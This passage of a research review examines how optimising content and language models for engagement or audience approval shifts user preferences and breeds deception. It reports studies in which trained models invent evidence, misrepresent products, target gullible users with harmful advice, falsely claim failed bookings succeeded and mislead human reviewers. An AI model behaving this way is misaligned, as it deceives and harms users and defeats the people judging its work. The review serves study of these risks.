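Besides changing its content, a loop can raise its figures by changing who is watching or what they like. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's output changes the data it receives later. A system that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

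An audience changes most easily when some of its members leave. Suppose the gardening channel has 1,000 followers, of whom half click on 10 per cent of the warnings they see and half click on 2 per cent. A warning shown to everyone gets 60 clicks, a rate of 6 per cent. If 400 of the less interested half stop following, the next warning gets 52 clicks from 600 people, a rate of 8.7 per cent. A loop that compares click rates would record a large improvement, although the channel has lost both followers and clicks.

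Tastes can change too. Suppose item A gets 5 clicks in each of two rounds, while item B gets 4 in the first and 7 in the second because seeing it once has given some people a taste for it. A rule that maximises clicks one round at a time selects A, by 5 to 4, but one that maximises total clicks over both rounds selects B, by 11 to 10.

An operator can also arrive at B without any planning. Suppose one account always posts A and another always posts B, and after two rounds the operator closes the account with fewer clicks. The B account survives only because its first round changed its audience's taste, and the operator may not know about that change. If each round had reached new people, B would have earned 4 clicks both times and lost by 8 to 10.

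Krueger and colleagues produced this effect with very simple learners. A learner that cooperated lost half a point at once and gained a full point in the next round, but each learner was trained to maximise only its score in the present round. Learners trained alone by the standard method almost never came to cooperate. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behaviour, because the learners that scored well were those that had cooperated earlier.

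Measuring over a shorter period did not reliably prevent this. Cooperation sometimes spread even when the replacement step followed every round, likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so is collecting the reward. Similarly, an operator who ranks accounts by yesterday's clicks could favour an account that has spent months shaping its followers.

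The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which seeing a topic raised a user's interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Replacing weak learners with copies of strong ones made predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers wrote those reactions into the simulation, so the result shows what this selection does if audiences can be shaped. It doesn't show how far real audiences can be.

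#### What the shift costs the user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how well users would fare, judged by their initial preferences. In their simulation, users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the whole sequence.

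The long-sighted recommender pushed users' tastes strongly towards one spot and earned more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 against 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, it did much worse, at −0.08 against 1.99. It also did worse by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which shifting tastes would raise engagement, and real platforms may not work that way.

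Original tastes are also a questionable standard. Someone who came to love botany through a gardening channel would score badly by that standard, but few people would call the change a harm. Carroll and colleagues accept that tastes change naturally and that a system shouldn't try to prevent this. But people may endorse a change only after it has happened to them, so there is no fixed answer to what an audience would endorse on reflection.

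Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, look at why the system made its choices rather than judging the new tastes. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have led it to recommend something else if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Recommending item B in the two-round example meets this definition, because the planner would have dropped it if each round had reached new people.

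In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later. For the left-wing users, the trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out what they liked and the second quarter to show them mainly right-wing articles, then returned to left-wing ones. It used this kind of tampering on every type of user except the centrist.

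Rough arithmetic shows how that detour can bring more clicks. Thirty left-wing articles with a click rate of 40 per cent would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles brought only 0.8 clicks but raised the later click rate to 60 per cent, the remaining 22 articles would bring 13.2, for a total of 14. The calculation assumes that opposing views make people more partisan, an idea Kasirzadeh and Evans took from earlier studies and simplified heavily. A channel is also less able to do this than a recommender, because it doesn't choose what each person sees next. It is more likely to gain clicks as in the example of the two accounts, where an operator keeps whatever content has grown an audience suited to that content.

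### Many loops and one recommender

Loops also compete for space in the same feed. Suppose ten channels share 10,000 showings a day equally. The first to adopt sensational thumbnails takes showings from the other nine. Once all ten use them, each channel is back to 1,000 showings, and viewers see a feed full of sensational thumbnails. No channel can give them up alone without losing showings to the others.

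Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, simulated a platform with its users, creators and recommender. In one set of runs, a language model used current trends and each creator's recent results to write three-day posting plans for some or all creators, while any others followed a fixed template. The researchers measured how concentrated views were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when views are spread equally and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one place.

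The plans made little difference. Average watch time was 9.67 seconds with them and 9.68 without, and views were slightly less concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.942 compared with 0.953. Creators' income from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6 per cent, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

The larger effect came in a second set of runs, where the platform used a language model to forecast which hashtags would become popular and promoted them in advance. Watch time rose from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds, a gain of 1.3 per cent, while the Gini coefficient for views rose from 0.886 to 0.964. A rule that promoted hashtags only after they had begun to rise barely changed either figure. Views became more concentrated, but the range of topics did not narrow, since the variety of hashtags stayed the same.

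These results suggest that whoever controls exposure has more influence over who gets seen than the creators do, even when every creator has a model to help. But each condition ran only three times, and the simulated viewers followed programmed rules, so a tenth of a second of extra watch time is weak evidence about real viewers. The study also did not measure whether anyone was better off.

### Is engagement evidence of value?

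One argument for using engagement to measure what people want is that they have other things to do, so spending ten minutes on a video is some evidence that they value it. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, and people may describe who they would like to be. Survey answers are also scarce, whereas every view is recorded. And an operator who overrides the engagement figures may only be replacing the audience's taste with their own.

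If this is right, people should want more of what an engagement ranking selects. The Twitter audit weakly supports this for tweets in general but contradicts it for political ones. Earlier internal tests at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. On politics, where the ranking added the most anger, time spent therefore conflicted with what people said they wanted.

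The defender can reply that stated wishes are no better a guide, and the audit partly supports this. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had asked for more like them. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking could choose only from those twenty or so tweets, so it could not add civil tweets from the other side if there were none. A quick answer about a single tweet also falls well short of a considered judgement about how to spend one's time.

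Engagement is most reliable as a measure when the options differ only in how well they give people what they came for, as with two accurate titles for the same video on pruning roses. It becomes less reliable when a loop can also make items more misleading or more likely to leave people wanting more, because those changes raise engagement too.

A more ambitious defence is to measure for longer, for example by tracking whether people return after six months. People eventually leave a channel that wastes their time, so this should catch the worst clickbait and other content they come to resent. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave only when they expect no benefit from a visit, so staying shows that they gain something but not how much. A longer measure also rewards a loop for changing its audience. In the two-round example, the longer measure favoured item B, and in Carroll and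 colleagues' simulation, the recommender with the longest planning horizon served its users' original tastes worst.

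## Does optimising for audience response make content deceptive or manipulative?

A loop that keeps whatever raises engagement will keep false claims if they raise it. Researchers have mostly studied how often this happens by training language models to win over a simulated audience, in which other language models play customers, voters or jurors. Deception usually increased, by anything from a few extra deceptive messages in a thousand to several invented facts in every conversation.

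### Manipulation that nobody planned

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing people's beliefs or behaviour through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Many definitions assume that the manipulator intends to manipulate, but a script that compares click counts has no intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how the idea could apply when no designer intends any manipulation, using four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

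Suppose the gardening channel's language model happens to write the title "This common fertiliser is poisoning your dog", with no source for the claim. The video wins its test, and the program stores "warn of a danger to pets" as its instruction.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases its reward in training. The channel has an incentive to mislead because falsely alarming titles attract clicks, and it had that incentive before the model wrote the title. But a system may never discover a tactic that would increase its reward. It may also mislead people without any incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

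To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful act by a system trying options at random. The first fertiliser title is an accident of this kind, but by the tenth the program is repeating the tactic because it gets clicks. Nothing in the loop plans, and nobody decided to adopt the tactic, but the program would drop it if the clicks stopped. Carroll and colleagues suggest this kind of adaptation as one way to measure intent.

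Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The channel's viewers presumably know that it is run to get clicks. They don't know that the claim has no source, or that software kept it because it alarmed earlier viewers. There is no agreement on which of these things a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert.

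Whether content harms someone depends on what would have happened without it. A viewer who throws away a safe fertiliser has lost a little money, while one who starts reading labels may be better off. In politics, people will disagree about which changes of mind are harmful. But leaving harm out would make the definition too broad, because it would cover a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

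More recent definitions would classify the fertiliser title differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The title fits this definition only if the wish for clicks counts as hidden. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "behavioral deception" for misleading output that comes from training or statistical patterns rather than from pursuit of a goal that deception serves. The title fits this description if only the language model that wrote it is considered, but the loop around the model is optimised for clicks.

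Lawyers can avoid asking what software intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, as in negligence. An operator who knows that alarm raises clicks, and lets software select for clicks, can foresee a title like the fertiliser one.

True statements can deceive. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can describe real plane crashes. The experiments below mostly count false or unsupported statements, which are easier to detect, so they probably miss some deception.

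### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for an audience's approval makes a model less honest. They used two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for every task required the models to stay faithful to the source.

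For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who commented on both versions and chose one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the version most personas preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the personas' comments. The competing versions therefore came from the same model, much as in the gardening channel's tests.

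GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages from each model for problematic content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
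| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Every rate rose except Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell with both methods. Text feedback raised Qwen's rate on the same task by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama started at about 80 posts and ended at 57, so Qwen's rate was still lower after training.

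In two of the three tasks, the paper's abstract pairs a gain from one training run with harms from another. For sales, it reports a 6.3 per cent increase alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, while the rise in deception comes from text feedback. For elections, it reports Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside increases in disinformation and populist language from a Qwen run, in which vote share rose by 2.4 per cent. The social media figures come from a single run. The gains in all three tasks are percentage points above an even split of the personas' choices.

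Harm still rises alongside success in most cases in the matched figures, but the amounts are small. Llama's 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches in 1,024. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1 per cent, is about five extra pitches, and it came with a sales gain of less than a tenth of a point.

The labels are also broader than what GPT-4o looked for. "Disinformation" meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, so a correct figure from the model's memory would count but an invented quotation would not. One flagged post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from "at least 78" to 80. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in an honest speech. People reviewed 20 messages for each kind of problem and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. A sample that small could easily miss a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,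 which would be enough to explain all the misrepresentation found in Qwen before training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The average gains in approval were at least as large as before. On average, populist language rose by 19.3 per cent and misrepresentation by 18.0 per cent, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Some of the harms therefore depend on the simulated audience.

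Thirty-eight people also chose between pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and the other after training on text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers. This is good evidence that approval from simulated customers can carry over to real ones, at least for stated preferences.

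GPT-4o flagged 2.6 per cent of this model's pitches, so only one or two of the 49 would be expected to contain a misrepresentation. Nearly all of the preference must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, so it is not evidence that people reward deception. The survey did not test whether people noticed or believed false claims, or cover the election or social media tasks.

### A prosecutor that invents evidence

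It is easier to recognise an invented fact when the model has a fixed list of permitted ones. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built such a setting from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor, has the list of evidence and argues for conviction over three rounds. A larger model plays the juror and states the probability of guilt after each round. The prosecutor's reward is

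final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encourages a correctly laid out answer. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the argument is true.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, the method that ByteDance used for its advertisements. A stubborn juror started with a 10 per cent belief that the defendant was guilty. The smaller model, acting as prosecutor, raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. Over the same 100 steps, its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, for example, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house.

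The rules of the game made such inventions effective. The juror could not see the list of evidence and was instructed that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true. The stubborn juror was also told to discount vague arguments and demand specific, corroborated proof. The prosecutor could meet the demand for specifics by inventing a detailed witness or document.

A juror who takes every claim as true is swayed as much by an invented document as by a real one. If the juror starts with a 10 per cent belief in guilt, the odds are 1 to 9. A piece of evidence that is ten times as likely to exist when the defendant is guilty raises the odds to 10 to 9, a belief of 53 per cent. A second, independent piece of the same strength raises the belief to 92 per cent.

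This may be why the models fabricated more against the stubborn juror. By the end of training, nearly every trial against that juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73 per cent of trials against a neutral juror who started at 50 per cent. The fabrication also carried over to two games the models had not trained on, one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and another in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

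Honest tactics could work too. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials, controlling for differences between cases and prompts. The tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe, but also several legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish legitimate tactics from the rest, so training could favour whichever effective tactics were easiest to find. Inventing evidence may have been easy to find because it works whatever the evidence in a case, whereas a good argument depends on that evidence.

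#### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model doesn't. To tell them apart, they collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. In one version of the test, the model saw the case and the evidence outside the game. In the other, it was back in the role of prosecutor, just before the point where the claim had appeared, and had to answer truthfully for the court record.

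Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the inventions had become more blatant. But when all the models judged the same claims, those with more training accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes when acting as prosecutor than when not. Some inventions therefore look like deception and others like hallucination, and training seems to have weakened the models' ability to tell invention from evidence. However, a wrong answer given as prosecutor is hard to interpret, because a model trained to win may still be arguing its case.

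Wei and colleagues added lessons in recognising invented evidence to the models' training. The models became almost perfect at identifying invented claims but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. This suggests that failing to recognise invented evidence was not the only reason they produced it, so teaching them to recognise it may not be a sufficient remedy.

### Rules, clean examples and penalties

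Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of 31 permitted and 11 forbidden tactics. Before training, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by only 6.2 per cent for the smaller model and 13.8 per cent for the larger. Having the models first imitate trials without forbidden tactics helped more. With examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1 and 16.4 per cent respectively. But once training rewarded only the change in belief, the models soon returned to forbidden tactics, sometimes listing what was forbidden in their written reasoning just before doing it.

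Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic used in a trial. A prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 from a juror who starts at 10 per cent, so using three kinds of forbidden tactic cancels even a perfect result. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training with this penalty.

| Starting point | Forbidden tactics, 4B | Forbidden tactics, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
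|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Combining rules, clean examples and penalties worked best on both counts, probably because the examples gave the models honest tactics to build on. Examples the models wrote themselves added little. The models trained with this combination were comparable to untrained GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in their balance of persuasion and honesty, but still less persuasive than models trained without a penalty.

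The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be partly because it counts each kind of tactic only once per trial, so a prosecutor who has invented one fact can invent five more without further penalty.

#### What honesty costs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

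(listener's error after the conversation − error before it) / number of the speaker's turns

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. The seller says "you'll never worry about parking", and the buyer's estimate rises to 90 per cent. The error in the buyer's belief has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, although the seller never mentioned a garage. A count of false statements could miss this error, which belief misalignment is meant to measure. Across 60 dialogues, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, higher than any of the four other measures tested.

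Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower on belief misalignment than the base model when giving nutrition advice (0.13 against 0.44), a task that rewards accurate information. It scored higher than the base model when selling houses (0.49 against 0.37), where a seller can gain from hiding a fault.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the raw model on whole conversations about houses, with a penalty for belief misalignment. The best run scored 0.11 for misalignment, 77.6 per cent below the instruction-following version's 0.49. It scored 0.40 on the selling task, compared with 0.53. That is a considerable loss for a seller, although the paper describes it as not significant.

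The training method, rather than honesty, may have caused that loss, because a run trained only to sell also scored 0.40. A simpler method, imitating a filtered set of dialogues, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the selling score at 0.52. At least in this game, a developer could remove about half of the measured deception with almost no loss in selling score.

### Learning whom to deceive

A tactic that works on a few people and annoys everyone else will usually fail in a channel that shows all its viewers the same thing. Suppose a tactic raises the click rate by 20 percentage points among 2 per cent of viewers and lowers it by 1 point among the rest. Showing it to everyone lowers the overall click rate by about 0.6 points, but showing it only to the susceptible 2 per cent raises the overall rate by 0.4 points.

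Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that chatbots can learn to distinguish susceptible users from others. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit, and some approved of replies that encouraged it. Short background descriptions portrayed these susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit among them while giving everyone else suitable advice. In further tests, the model still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

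Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with that share of susceptible users from the original.

The usual remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had another model veto harmful conversations before training. In a flight-booking task, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. The veto stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning the weather at their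 destination.

When allowed to reason in writing first, a trained model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, as it would be in a person, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that training on feedback from biased users made models more dishonest, even without deliberately deceptive training data.

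A content loop can target people in this way only if it has information about each viewer and can vary what they see. The gardening channel lacks both, but a system like Kuaishou's qualifies because it uses each user's profile to make them a separate advertisement. The published test of that system did not check for targeted deception.

### Would real audiences reward the same things?

The simulated audiences in these experiments differ from people in ways that could exaggerate the effect or hide it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgements of arguments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to novelty and emotion. Training on such an audience could therefore produce more invented statistics and less fear-mongering than training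 on people.

Giving the simulated readers personalities doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked models to pick the winners of 190 past Upworthy headline tests. GPT-4.1 was right 61.7 per cent of the time as a generic reader but only 42.0 per cent as a panel of ten personas. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar gap. The panel did better than the generic reader on Reddit posts, so the result may not hold for other material.

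Unlike Wei and colleagues' juror, people can also learn from being misled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received outside feedback on the right answers adjusted their trust in a language model to match its track record, though far from perfectly. A channel's viewers seldom get such feedback, so someone who throws away a safe fertiliser may never find out that it was safe.

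Language models also did most of the judging. In Wei and colleagues' main experiments, a single model played the juror, identified the forbidden tactics and supplied the penalty, so a prosecutor could have learned to avoid detection by that model rather than to avoid dishonesty. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts in a sample of 30 trials, but they saw the verdicts before giving their own. The benefits of the combined remedy carried over to a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

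All the models trained in these experiments were small by current standards. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern at 14 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues at up to 27 billion. It is unclear what these results imply for the strongest models, which should be better at finding honest arguments but also at inventing claims that a judge won't catch.

The best evidence that real people can reward deception comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them and a bonus for being right. The model's training used a standard reward model built from human preferences, with no incentive designed to produce deception. After training, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the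 answers were barely more accurate. They accepted 70.2 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent.

The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and with consistent but false arguments. In a similar programming test, it learned to write faulty code that passed the simple checks people tend to run. These reviewers were paid to find mistakes, and someone scrolling through a feed has less reason to look for them.

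## How much can optimised content change beliefs and behaviour?

A person can click on a video, watch all of it and leave a comment without changing their mind. People also often find a written message persuasive if they like it, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that making a message more likeable does not necessarily change attitudes. A content loop has no data on belief unless somebody asks viewers what they think, so it can raise engagement without anyone knowing whether it persuades people.

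### The cost of measuring belief

Suppose the gardening channel's operator wants viewers to support a ban on peat compost, and half of them already do. Detecting a rise from 50 to 51 per cent takes about 39,200 survey answers for each version of a video, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If one viewer in a hundred answers the survey, each version needs 3.9 million showings, which would take almost 11 years at 1,000 a day. With the same number of daily showings, the channel can tell a 4 per cent click rate from a 6 per cent one in two days.

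Purchases, donations and sign-ups are easier to select for because they leave a record. If a new ending raises the share of viewers who join a mailing list from 1 to 2 per cent, about 2,300 showings of each version are enough to detect the difference.

An operator with money can also pay for data on how content changes beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*n* selection using predicted belief change instead of clicks. This method added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model rose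 from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations brought no clear gain. One possible reason is that some of those conversations ranked high only because the person was easy to persuade.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The reward model was one part of a much larger project, which *Science* published in 2025. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They moved people about 9 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Among those who talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

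The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made the strongest models less accurate. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

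The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Fabrication worked better on the simulated juror described earlier, but that juror had instructions to believe whatever the prosecutor revealed.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in recent American, Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). That is more than video advertisements typically achieve, and Lin and colleagues still found roughly a third of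 the effect more than a month later. Accuracy suffered here too, especially when the chatbots supported right-wing positions, as *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes.

In both projects, people had agreed to take part in a study and then gave a chatbot several minutes of attention. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

### What personalisation adds

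The best-known evidence for personalised persuasion has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a person who lacked them. Excluding ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812/2.812 = 0.644).

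That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal details also beat GPT-4 without them (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 they published a correction of a calculation error, which changed the value to 0.07. The estimated advantage is still large, but its confidence interval runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds, so the experiment doesn't show that the personal details helped.

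Larger studies suggest that personalisation helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations, including a reward model trained on people's attitudes and demographic details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are compatible with the higher click rates of Kuaishou's personalised advertisements, because a viewer may click on a product that suits them without being persuaded of anything new. A platform with years of data on someone's behaviour might also personalise better than these researchers could.

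### Posts, pictures and video

Most of what a content loop publishes can't reply to readers, so experiments with fixed messages are a better guide to its effects than experiments with conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some people a 200-word message instead of a conversation. Conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive than messages with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

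Other results for text vary widely. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and their views moved by 9.74 points on average. The study had no comparison group that read nothing.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 people texts on ten disputed issues. Texts that GPT-4 had personalised for each reader produced an average change of 0.055 on the study's scale, about the same as neutral texts (0.056). Texts from a small model produced a change of 0.103 before it was trained on persuasive arguments and 0.178 afterwards. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. Training on clicks uses the same kind of data, but these pairs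 came from arguments the model had already learned from, which may have left it little to gain. The researchers measured opinions straight after reading, so they can't say whether any of the changes lasted.

A better model may not help a loop much with fixed messages either. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested 200-word texts and found that persuasiveness rose less and less as models got larger.

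Realistic images can work against the person who publishes them. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action when artificial origin is suspected* (2026) reports three experiments in which such images increased fear, sadness and guilt, but also made people feel manipulated, which made them angrier and more inclined to argue back. This resistance was stronger when people suspected or knew that the images were artificial.

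There is little evidence on how much generated video changes beliefs. *CogenPVG* (2026) presents a system that combines several models to make persuasive clips, for example in favour of buying a used car. Thirty-six people compared the persuasiveness of its clips with that of clips from other systems, but the published measure of attitude change comes from AI models that were given the videos. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 matched pairs of generated and human-made videos and linked overconfidence in telling them apart to a greater intention to share, though a widely shared video may not change many people's beliefs.

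### Getting people to act

An operator who can't observe belief might select for donations or signatures instead, but evidence in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) counts against assuming that belief follows. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those the chatbots tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

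The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, gave a similar result. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and help with planning the action, raised signing by 23.7 points.

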